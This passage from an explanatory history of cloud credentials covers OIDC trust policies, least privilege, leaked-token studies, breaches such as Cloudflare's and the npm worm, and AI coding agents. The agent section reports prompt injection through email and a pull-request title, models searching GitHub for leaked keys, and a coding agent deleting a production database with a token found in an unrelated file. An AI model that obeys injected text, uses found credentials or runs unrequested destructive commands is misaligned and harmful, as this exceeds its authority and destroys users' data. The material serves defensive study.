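A company's build system turns its programmers' code into a finished program, tests it and often installs it in the cloud. This work requires wide access, and the system often runs on another company's machines. GitHub Actions, for example, runs automated jobs called workflows on GitHub's machines. According to GitHub, companies usually created a permanent cloud key and stored a copy in GitHub, and the workflow used that key on every run.

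In late 2021 GitHub introduced an alternative based on OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements about identity. The package registry npm later adopted the same method for publishing software. One system accepts another's statements about who is calling, an arrangement known as federation. Suppose the company Acme keeps the code for its online shop in a repository called `acme/shop` and wants a workflow to install each new version on AWS:

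1. An administrator tells AWS to accept statements from GitHub and creates a role. In the role's trust policy, she specifies which workflows may use it.
2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for a token. GitHub signs a short statement that names the repository, the branch (a separate line of work on the code), the issuer and the audience.
3. The workflow sends this token to AWS and asks for the role.
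4. AWS checks the token and returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.

Acme no longer has to store a cloud key in GitHub. In step 4, AWS checks that:

- the signature matches GitHub's published public key;
- the issuer is one that the administrator registered;
- the token hasn't expired;
- the audience is AWS;
- the subject, a line of text such as `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main`, fits the pattern in the trust policy.

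The last check is easy to get wrong. GitHub signs all its customers' tokens as the same issuer, so a stranger's workflow can get a token with a valid signature and the right audience. Only the subject distinguishes that token from one of Acme's. The table shows what different subject patterns allow.

| Subject pattern in the trust policy | Workflows that can get the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` | Those on the main branch of the shop's repository |
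| `repo:acme/shop:*` | Any in the shop's repository |
| `repo:acme/*` | Any in Acme's repositories |
| `repo:acme*` | Also any belonging to an organization whose name starts with "acme" |
| `*`, or no condition on the subject | Any on GitHub |

The fourth pattern differs from the third by one slash, but a stranger can match it by registering an organization called acme-tools. The security conference slides *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Insomni'hack, 2024) show this mistake and the two in the last row. To exploit any of them, an attacker has to know or guess the victim's AWS account number and the role's name. These roles typically have broad permissions because they install software.

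Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* reports that the company's security staff often saw trust policies that let outside repositories obtain an organization's role. Tinder's recommended policy blocks outside repositories, but it still accepts any repository in the organization whose name begins with a given prefix, which is broader access than a job in one repository needs. Datadog Security Labs' *IAM role can be assumed by any GitHub Action* advises naming the organization and repository, and optionally the branch.

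Even an exact pattern relies on a name that could later belong to someone else. Astrix Security, which sells tools for managing such credentials, pointed out that if a company gives up its organization name on GitHub, someone else can register it, recreate the repository and match the old trust policy. GitHub now supports "immutable" subjects, which should prevent this for repositories that use them.

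A correct trust policy ensures only that the workflow comes from the right place. If someone adds malicious code to Acme's main branch, or to a library the build uses, that code runs inside the approved workflow and can use the role until the job ends.

Adoption of temporary credentials varies by cloud provider. In Datadog's 2026 data, 54% of organizations that used GitHub Actions with AWS relied only on temporary credentials, up from 37% in 2024. The figure was 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. Another 52% of Azure users had set up temporary credentials but still used permanent keys as well, which a thief could still steal.

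### Converting the nightly backup

Suppose the company's backup script now runs on an AWS virtual machine and copies an AWS-hosted customer database to S3. Years ago, an engineer in a hurry pasted an administrator's access key into the script's configuration file. The key never expires and gives control of everything in the company's AWS account.

The engineer first works out what the script needs. AWS can produce a draft policy from its logs, listing the permissions a role used during a chosen period. The draft leaves out anything the script does only once a year and includes anything it did by mistake, so she has to review it. The backup needs only two permissions, one to log in to the customer database and one to upload files to a single folder.

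She creates two roles. The first, `backup-machine`, belongs to the virtual machine, and its only permission is to request the second, `nightly-backup`. She does this because credentials from the metadata service can last six hours, while credentials that one role requests for another last at most one. The trust policy for `nightly-backup` is:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
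    "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/backup-machine"},
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Condition": {"IpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "192.0.2.10/32"}}
  }]
}
```

The long string after "Principal" is AWS's full name for the first role, including the company's account number. The condition requires the request to come from the backup machine's public address, so a thief who copies the machine's six-hour credentials to his own computer can't use them there to get the backup's credentials.

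The permission policy has two entries:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {"Effect": "Allow",
     "Action": "rds-db:connect",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:rds-db:us-east-1:111122223333:dbuser:db-EXAMPLE123/backup_reader"},
    {"Effect": "Allow",
     "Action": "s3:PutObject",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-backups/customers/*"}
  ]
}
```

The first entry lets the script log in to one database as the user `backup_reader`. It doesn't limit what that user can do there, because the database keeps its own list of permissions. The engineer therefore also runs three commands in the database, which in this example is PostgreSQL:

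```
CREATE USER backup_reader;
GRANT rds_iam TO backup_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO backup_reader;
```

The second command lets the user log in with an AWS credential instead of a password. The third lets it read the existing tables and nothing else. If a programmer adds a table next month, the backup will fail until she grants access to that table.

The second entry in the permission policy lets the script upload files, but an S3 upload replaces any existing file with the same name, so a faulty script could overwrite last week's copy. She turns on versioning, which makes S3 keep the earlier file, and does not give the role permission to delete old versions.

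She then changes the script to use the roles, tests it for a few nights and deletes the administrator's key, which would otherwise keep working. At two each morning the script now does the following:

1. It gets the machine's credentials from the metadata service.
2. It uses them to request `nightly-backup` and receives credentials that last one hour.
3. With these it creates a login token for the database, which lasts 15 minutes. The database checks the token only at login, so the connection can stay open longer.
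4. It reads the tables and uploads the copy to the folder.

If the copying takes three hours, the script repeats the second step before each hour is up, without needing a person or a stored secret.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret in the configuration file** | An administrator's access key | None |
| **Lifetime** | Until somebody deletes the key | One hour for the backup's credentials, up to six for the machine's |
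| **Access to databases** | Full control of every database in the account | Reading one |
| **Access to storage** | Reading, changing and deleting every file | Uploading to one folder |
| **A bug swaps source and destination** | The script can overwrite the live database | The database refuses the write |
| **A thief copies the backup's credential and leaves** | He controls the account until somebody notices | He has at most an hour, and can read customer records only if he can reach the database over the network |
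| **An intruder stays on the machine** | He controls the account | He can read the customer database whenever he likes until somebody removes him |
| **Name in AWS's logs** | The administrator's | The backup role's |

The customer records remain exposed in the last two cases because the backup has to read them. The company could reduce this risk by running nothing else on the backup machine and blocking outside connections to it.

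The company also has to trust AWS to keep its customers' machines apart and to give each role's credentials only to the right machine. It has to trust everyone who can change the script or install software on the backup machine, and every program running there, because any of those programs can request the same credentials as the script. Administrators can still edit either policy or attach the role to another machine, so their own credentials need to be well protected. If a build system installs the backup script, the build system's role may also be able to make these changes. Anyone who can change the code on the main branch could then restore all the permissions the engineer removed from the backup.

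## 2022 to 2026: Leaked tokens and enforced expiry

By the end of 2021, a company could run its backups and builds in the cloud without storing a permanent key. But existing keys kept working, and programmers kept making more. Most of what researchers know about these keys comes from leaks.

### How many leaked keys still work

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets in code, scans the changes (called commits) that programmers publish on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

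GitGuardian's business benefits from a large count, and this one should be interpreted with care. It includes ordinary passwords and other strings that nobody can test automatically, so some may never have given access to anything. GitGuardian also reports that public commits grew by 43% that year, which means the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

GitGuardian's retests are more informative because they cover only secrets it had confirmed were working. Nearly 70% of those confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Owners therefore disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets between those two tests. At that rate, half of the secrets still working in January 2026 would still work nearly eight years later. Owners who act seem to act early, since 23% of the secrets leaked in 2025 had stopped working by the time of the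 test. If all these credentials had expired after 90 days, none of the 2022 group would have worked beyond the spring of 2023.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on websites. For *Keys on Doormats*, they searched about 10 million sites for keys to 14 services, including AWS, GitHub and the payment company Stripe, and tested each match with a harmless request. Of about 2 million strings that looked like keys, only 1,748 worked. Most of the false matches came from one loose search pattern for GitHub tokens, but the gap still shows that a count of suspected secrets can be a poor guide to the number that work. Archived copies of the pages showed that the working keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years, the furthest back the researchers looked.

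Many of these keys leaked even though nobody had typed them into a web page. A programmer keeps a key in a server setting and refers to it by name in the code. The tool that packs the site's code into one file then replaces the name with the key, and the server sends that file to every visitor. A scan of the original code doesn't detect the leak because that code contains only the key's name.

### Why owners leave them working

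Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. The number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Taking a key off a page doesn't disable it, so anyone who saved the page can still use the key. Six months after the first email, 660 keys still worked. The counts of working keys are somewhat incomplete because a few services probably blocked the researchers' tests.

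Many owners left a key working even after a warning. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* explains that replacing a credential can mean changing code, deployment systems and shared configuration. GitGuardian says teams leave secrets in place because they fear an outage. Everyone will know which engineer caused an outage, but if she leaves the key alone and a thief uses it, the victims may be the company's customers.

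Some owners also thought their keys were harmless. One developer of software for radio transmitters used in drones and toys told the researchers that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the token had full access, and revoked it. Another owner had disguised the keys on a site to hide them from scanning tools.

The alternatives also took effort to learn. Krause, Klemmer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 109 developers for *Pushed by Accident* and found that 30.3% had experienced a leak, and that developers had little guidance on what to do after one. *It Should Be Easy but* (2025) reports that developers want to use secret management tools but struggle to adopt them, and often blame the documentation.

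### Permissions that nobody chose

The leaked GitHub tokens in *Keys on Doormats* also gave far more access than a website could need. The 119 tokens could change the code in 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token had access to 3,496 repositories. Somebody had already handled these tokens carelessly, so they may grant more access than most.

GitHub gives each job in an automated workflow a token that automatically expires when the job ends, but the token can still have more permissions than the job needs. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows and judged 99.8% of them over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it.

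People often repeat this figure without explaining what caused it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), for example, cite it in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* as evidence that least privilege rarely happens in practice. At the time of the original study, GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and only 900 of the 447,238 workflows had a line that changed the permissions. The researchers didn't measure what each workflow needed. They assumed that building and testing code requires only reading it. Some workflows must have needed more, because the researchers chose repositories where an automated account had made changes or posted something. The 99.8% figure is therefore very good evidence that people keep the default, but weaker evidence of how many workflows had permissions they didn't need.

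*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) came closer to measuring which permissions jobs need. It examined 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from popular repositories and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they required. Even a job with the right permissions can contain steps that have too many, because all the steps in a job share one token. A step that only lists changed files can use the permission that a later step needs to post comments. The researchers built a system that keeps the real token away from the steps and adds it only to requests that each step's policy allows. In their tests, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it, and each step took 7.9% longer on average.

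In February 2023, GitHub gave workflows read-only access by default in new organizations and new personal repositories. It left the settings of existing organizations and repositories unchanged (GitHub, 2023), presumably because a sudden change would have broken workflows that needed to write. That June, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it.

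Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* shows how slowly people change such settings themselves. It compares the 2022 and 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows, all in repositories that already existed when GitHub changed the default. The share that set no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Administrators may have chosen a read-only default for some of those repositories, so the share with unnecessary write access was probably lower than these figures.

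### Cloudflare: four credentials missed in a rotation

In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare tried to replace them all. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company's own account by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that staff missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because they wrongly believed these were unused.

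The intruders began trying the credentials 27 days after the Okta breach, on November 14. They used the token to get through Cloudflare's outer login system, then used one of the service accounts to get into Jira, where Cloudflare's engineers record bugs and tasks. That account belonged to Smartsheet, a planning application, and had administrator rights over Jira.

The intruders used those rights on November 16 to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare disabled the stolen one. On November 22 they installed software on the server that gave them continuous access. From there they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them onto the server. The next day they added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and found the fake employee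 account 48 minutes after that. The intruders' last activity was the following morning.

A one-day lifetime would have prevented the break-in, because the credentials would have expired almost four weeks before anyone tried them. A 90-day limit would have been much less reliable. By the calculation used earlier for Kerberos tickets, a 90-day key stolen at a random moment has only a 30% chance of expiring within 27 days.

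With narrower scope, the intruders would still have got in but could have done less. Without administrator rights, the Smartsheet account could not have created a second account or installed software, and disabling it would probably have ended their access to Jira. By contrast, the intruders got nothing important from another of the stolen accounts, which gave access to an AWS environment with no customer data and no connection to Cloudflare's main network.

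Cloudflare reported that the intruders reached no customer data, and the outside investigators it hired found nothing that its own staff had missed. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials and kept much of its technical staff on the cleanup until early January.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier's tokens for hundreds of companies

Drift is a chat program that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held an OAuth token for each of those companies. This made it the kind of target described in the discussion of refresh tokens. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired Mandiant to investigate a theft of these tokens in 2025, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the findings.

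1. Between March and June, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. He used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets.
2. He then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.
3. He used those tokens to read the customers' data directly.

The thefts from Salesforce took place between August 8 and 18, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder then searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords.

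Cloudflare was one of the hundreds of victims. Cloudflare (2025) traced the intruder's visits to its Salesforce account from August 12 to 17. The intruder spent most of that time working out how much data there was and how many requests were possible, then copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases on the last day in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesloft and Salesforce had disabled Drift's tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the theft until August 23.

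The token's scope mattered most here. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could get in touch. That might require adding records to Salesforce, but it's hard to see why it would require reading the text of every support case. If the token had only let Drift add new cases, the intruder could not have used it to copy the old ones.

Restricting the tokens to known IP addresses would also have helped. Drift's own requests came from a published list of addresses, while the intruder's came from rented servers and anonymizing networks. Salesforce could have refused the intruder's requests by address, much as an SSH server does with the "from" option. Cloudflare now recommends IP address restrictions for connections of this kind.

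A shorter token lifetime would have helped less. Five days passed between the intruder's first visit and the final copy, so a single one-hour access token would have expired before he finished. But he could have obtained another if he also had a refresh token or could return to Drift's AWS environment, and the export itself took only three minutes. Short lifetimes would have helped much more with the credentials in the support cases, because most of those credentials would have expired long before he read them.

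Salesloft disabled the affected OAuth tokens all at once by changing Drift's own secrets, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Salesloft has since stopped using GitHub personal access tokens, shortened login sessions and reduced permissions. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services every week.

### The npm worm

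In the September 2025 attack on npm, nobody had to try out the stolen credentials by hand. JavaScript programmers use npm, a registry owned by GitHub, to share packages of code, and one project may install hundreds of them. The malware, known as Shai-Hulud, was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It worked roughly like this:

1. A programmer or a build system installed an infected package, and the malware ran automatically.
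2. It searched the machine for passwords, keys and tokens, and published what it found in a public GitHub repository.
3. If it found an npm token that could publish packages, it looked up what else the token's owner maintained.
4. It added a copy of itself to those packages and published them as new versions, which other people then installed.

GitHub said it removed more than 500 infected packages. A second version spread in November. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines in the data that version stole. Of those machines, 59% were build systems, not programmers' own computers.

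Narrowly scoped tokens would have slowed the worm a great deal. Many maintainers used tokens that covered everything they published, whereas a token that could publish only one package would have let the worm infect only that package.

The worm used each token as soon as it found it, so it would have made little difference whether a token had a week left or a year. If tokens had existed only for the few minutes it takes to publish, the worm would have found none to use on most machines, though it could still have succeeded by running during the publishing job itself.

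### npm limits its tokens

GitHub had let npm users keep tokens that never expired. After the September attack, it announced that it would restrict them:

- New tokens that can publish packages last seven days unless the user chooses otherwise, and at most 90.
- npm's older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date, stopped working in December 2025.
- A programmer who logs in to npm from the command line gets a session that lasts two hours.

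GitHub also urged maintainers to use trusted publishing, which npm had introduced that July. It relies on the signed statements that build systems were already exchanging for cloud credentials. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package, and npm gives that workflow a short-lived credential for the package when it runs. Nobody has to store a token that malware could find between releases.

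As with cloud roles, malicious code running inside the approved workflow can still use the credential. Moazen and colleagues describe how, in March 2025, an attacker changed tj-actions/changed-files, a component that an estimated 23,000 repositories used in their workflows, to print their credentials in public logs.

The 90-day limit would hardly have slowed the worm. It addresses the problem seen in GitGuardian's retests, where an owner forgets a token and a thief finds it years later. It also makes stored tokens inconvenient, because somebody has to replace each one at least four times a year. That gives maintainers a reason to set up trusted publishing, as GitHub probably intended.

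GitHub was willing to break other people's release scripts because a stolen npm token mostly harms strangers. A maintainer who leaves a token on an old laptop saves some work, while thousands of people who install the package bear the risk. Warnings don't change that, as the emails to website owners showed, but a registry can because it decides which tokens to accept.

### Web certificates: from 398 days to 47

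Browser makers have a similar power over websites. A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular site. The site keeps the matching private key on its server. A thief who copies that key and can redirect visitors' traffic can pose as the site until the certificate expires. The issuer can revoke the certificate sooner, but browsers don't reliably check for revocation.

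In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted Apple's proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The schedule is therefore at its 200-day stage. The last figure allows for monthly renewal, with 31 days for the longest month, about half a month to spare and one extra day. The rules also shorten the period in which an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site. That period falls to ten days by 2029. This matters when a site changes hands, because the previous owner may still have a valid certificate for it.

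As with Kerberos tickets, shorter lifetimes help mainly against a thief who copies a key once and can't return for the next one. They also limit how long a certificate with outdated details remains valid.

### When expiry causes the outage

Expired credentials can also cause outages without an attack. On December 6, 2018, customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data connections for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied network equipment, traced the failure to an expired certificate in its software. About 32 million people used the network, including customers of smaller companies that relied on it.

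Shorter lifetimes make such failures more likely if people renew certificates by hand. A company with 1,000 certificates has to complete about 920 renewals a year if each certificate lasts 398 days, and almost 7,800 if each lasts 47 days. If its engineers forget one renewal in a thousand, the company goes from roughly one outage a year to eight.

Supporters of short lifetimes reply that renewal should be automated. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate issuer, has limited its certificates to 90 days since 2015, partly to push website owners to automate renewal. Automation also gives them time to fix a failure. If a program tries to renew a 47-day certificate when it is 30 days old and fails, the old certificate still works for 17 days, and the program can keep trying and alert an engineer. When a certificate lasts several years, the person who installed it may have left by the time it expires,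 and nobody may remember how to replace it.

This is a good solution for a website, but a less complete one for equipment that is hard to update or a program whose owner nobody can identify. These older systems tend to have the permanent keys that most need replacing.

Automatic renewal also depends on the issuer being available. On December 14, 2020, Google's systems stopped issuing user account credentials for 47 minutes because an automated quota system had wrongly cut the capacity of the service that handled them. Google could not verify who was making a request, so Gmail, YouTube and most of its other services failed for logged-in users.

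The harm such an outage does to unattended programs depends on how long their credentials last. Suppose an issuer is down for 47 minutes, and each program has a one-hour token that it tries to replace after 30 minutes. If a program's renewal falls due in the first 17 minutes of the outage, its token will expire before the issuer recovers. If renewals are spread evenly, that happens to 57% of the programs. If the tokens lasted 24 hours and programs tried to replace them after 12, none would fail.

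But the longer-lived tokens are also more useful to a thief. Each program replaces its token halfway through the token's lifetime, so a copy has at least half its lifetime left when it is stolen. On average it has three quarters left, which is 45 minutes for the one-hour token and 18 hours for the 24-hour one.

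## 2025 to 2026: AI agents with tokens made for scripts

A coding agent typically runs on a programmer's computer under her own account, so it can read the files that hold her scripts' keys. Many of those keys allow far more than the scripts need. The extra access matters more with an agent, which may try anything the key allows, than with a script, which performs only the operations written in its code.

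### What an agent does that a script doesn't

The nightly backup takes the same steps every night, so an engineer can work out from its logs which permissions it needs. If she asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed, she can't know in advance whether it will read the script, test the database connection, list the storage folder or change a setting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with older software agents, which chose from a predefined set of actions. An agent built on a language model turns a request into a plan, picks tools by reading their descriptions, and revises the plan as results come in. The operation it finally performs may be many steps removed from what the user asked for.

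Agents also act on the meaning of what they read. If a customer types "delete all records" into a comment field, the backup script copies those words like any others, but an agent that reads them may treat them as an instruction.

A script fails when its token lacks a permission, but an agent may search the machine for another token. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training, and that models had used leaked keys (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*). An overly broad token forgotten in a file used to do harm mainly if a thief found it, but now an agent that is allowed to run on the machine may find it and use it.

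The last difference is that agents record what they see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a command, and the user can tell it not to ask again. The tool then saves the approved command, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets, including database passwords and SSH credentials, from such approvals in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, as Tom Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents also published screenshots, some showing billing records, from more than 300 organizations.

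### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on behalf of outside users long before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory so that it could keep statistics in a file called STAT. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

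Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used its own authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the customer's output. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

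Least privilege would have solved only part of the problem. If the compiler had been able to write only to STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT and overwritten the statistics. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the tickets described at the start of this history. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. Since the customer had no ticket for the billing file, she couldn't have directed the compiler to it.

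The firewall in the Capital One breach was probably a confused deputy too, because it requested credentials on Paige Thompson's behalf.

### How prompt injection recreates the problem

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the company's agent answers support emails and can look up customer records. A stranger emails about an invoice and adds a line telling the agent to include the last hundred customers' addresses in its reply. If the agent obeys, the database receives a valid request from an account allowed to read those records. The stranger has used the agent's authority, as Tymshare's customer used the compiler's.

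Aonan Guan, a security researcher, and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University opened a GitHub pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) with a malicious instruction in its title. An Anthropic tool that reviews code for security flaws read the title and posted its own API key in a public comment. The same attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

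Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, so a programmer could have tracked where the name came from. A language model receives everything as one stream of text. In December 2025, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can stop this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, and he doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what it can do.

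David C also passes on a simple rule for setting those limits, from a discussion between two programmers. While a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could not look up any customer records. The rule is sound, but it excludes much of what people want agents to do, since an assistant that answers customers' email has to read their messages and look up information to answer them.

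*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after reading web pages, identifies another difference from Hardy's case. In the classic problem, the deputy is unsure whom it is serving, but here the agent is unsure what the user meant. She asked it to fetch a page, and the page contains instructions to send data somewhere, which could be part of the task. The paper also compares the attack to server-side request forgery, the method AWS believed Thompson had used. The attack on an agent is easier in one respect, because the attacker can describe what he wants in ordinary language and the agent works out the format of the request.

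For the same reason, capabilities help less with agents than they would have at Tymshare. Suppose the user gives her agent one capability to read the customer table and another to send email. Both are legitimate, but injected text can still get the agent to read the table and email it to a stranger. The agent still can't read the payroll, because neither capability covers it.

### Can the model decide whose instructions count?

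*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out which instructions to follow, using 135 pairs of scenarios at a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks an agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to email a client's contact list to someone. The agent should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo, but refuse if the author is an unverified outsider. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

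The researchers also examined four related open-source systems for running agents. All four checked whether a message could reach the agent, then passed it to the model as plain text, without the information the model needed to decide. The ten models tested carried out both versions in 55% of pairs and passed only 5.8%. Because the models received exactly the same text in both versions, those passes were luck, and even a more capable model could not have done better than chance.

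When each document was labeled with its author, verified or unverified, and the user's permissions were listed, the models passed 49% of pairs. They failed to carry out 37% of the requests they should have accepted, often because the material seemed sensitive. An outside check that blocked every forbidden action would have raised the pass rate only to 63%, since it can't make a model do a permitted task. The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may well do better.

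Siu and colleagues conclude that authorization belongs in the software around the model. Limiting a credential's scope is one way to do this, because the service that receives a request enforces the scope regardless of what the agent has read. This check is crude, because a database can refuse the agent access to payroll but can't determine whether a permitted request for a customer's address came from the user or from a stranger's email.

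### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

No attacker was involved in the best-known accident of this kind. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for their bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account:

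1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a storage disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains for its services.
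4. The agent sent Railway one command with that token. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held PocketOS's production database, the live data its customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

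Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon. It came the day after a Railway announcement on April 23, so the date was April 24. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he calls a confession. It listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. It is better evidence that the agent had been given the rules, and Crane confirms that they matched Cursor's instructions and his own. The rules were only text for the model to read, "advisory, not enforcing" in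 Crane's words, so they didn't prevent the deletion.

### What the token allowed

Crane's main complaint is about the token. He writes that nothing in Railway's process for creating it warned him that it could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has an administrator's full power, and says customers had been asking for narrower ones for years.

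Railway's account is different. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four kinds of access:

- an account token, which reaches everything in all the customer's workspaces
- a workspace token
- a project token, which the customer can limit to one environment, such as staging
- OAuth, for other companies' programs, with permissions the user grants individually

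PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed but admits that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of limit. Railway's first three kinds of token differ in which resources they can reach. Crane wanted a limit on operations, with a token that could only change domains, and of the four kinds only OAuth appears to offer that. Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment. But PocketOS presumably used its token for the domains of its live service, so a project token for the production environment might have been the narrowest one that would work. That token could presumably still have deleted the production volume. GitHub's `repo` scope has the same defect, because it can't be limited to reading.

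### Recovery and delayed deletion

When Crane published his account thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has since got all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer sets up its own. The customer's own backups had seemed to be gone because the old command the agent used deleted them along with the volume.

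Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, because Railway had designed the API for scripts and assumed their deletions were intentional. After the accident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

Delayed deletion works well here because people usually notice a missing database quickly. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But 48 hours is short for data that nobody uses every day. If an agent deletes an archive at 5 p.m. on Friday and somebody looks for it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed. The delay also works only if the agent has no other command that skips it.

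Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. The service offers a fixed set of tools, but his conclusion that an agent can't "go rogue" there is too confident, because an agent that can also run commands on the programmer's machine isn't confined to those tools. The PocketOS agent did its damage by finding a token on disk and calling the API directly.

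### METR: an agent that revealed its key

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, lost an API key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal AWS machine and controlled them through a website that was supposed to require a Google login. AI had written most of the website's code. A flaw in the code silently turned off the login requirement and left the site open to anyone for several days, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

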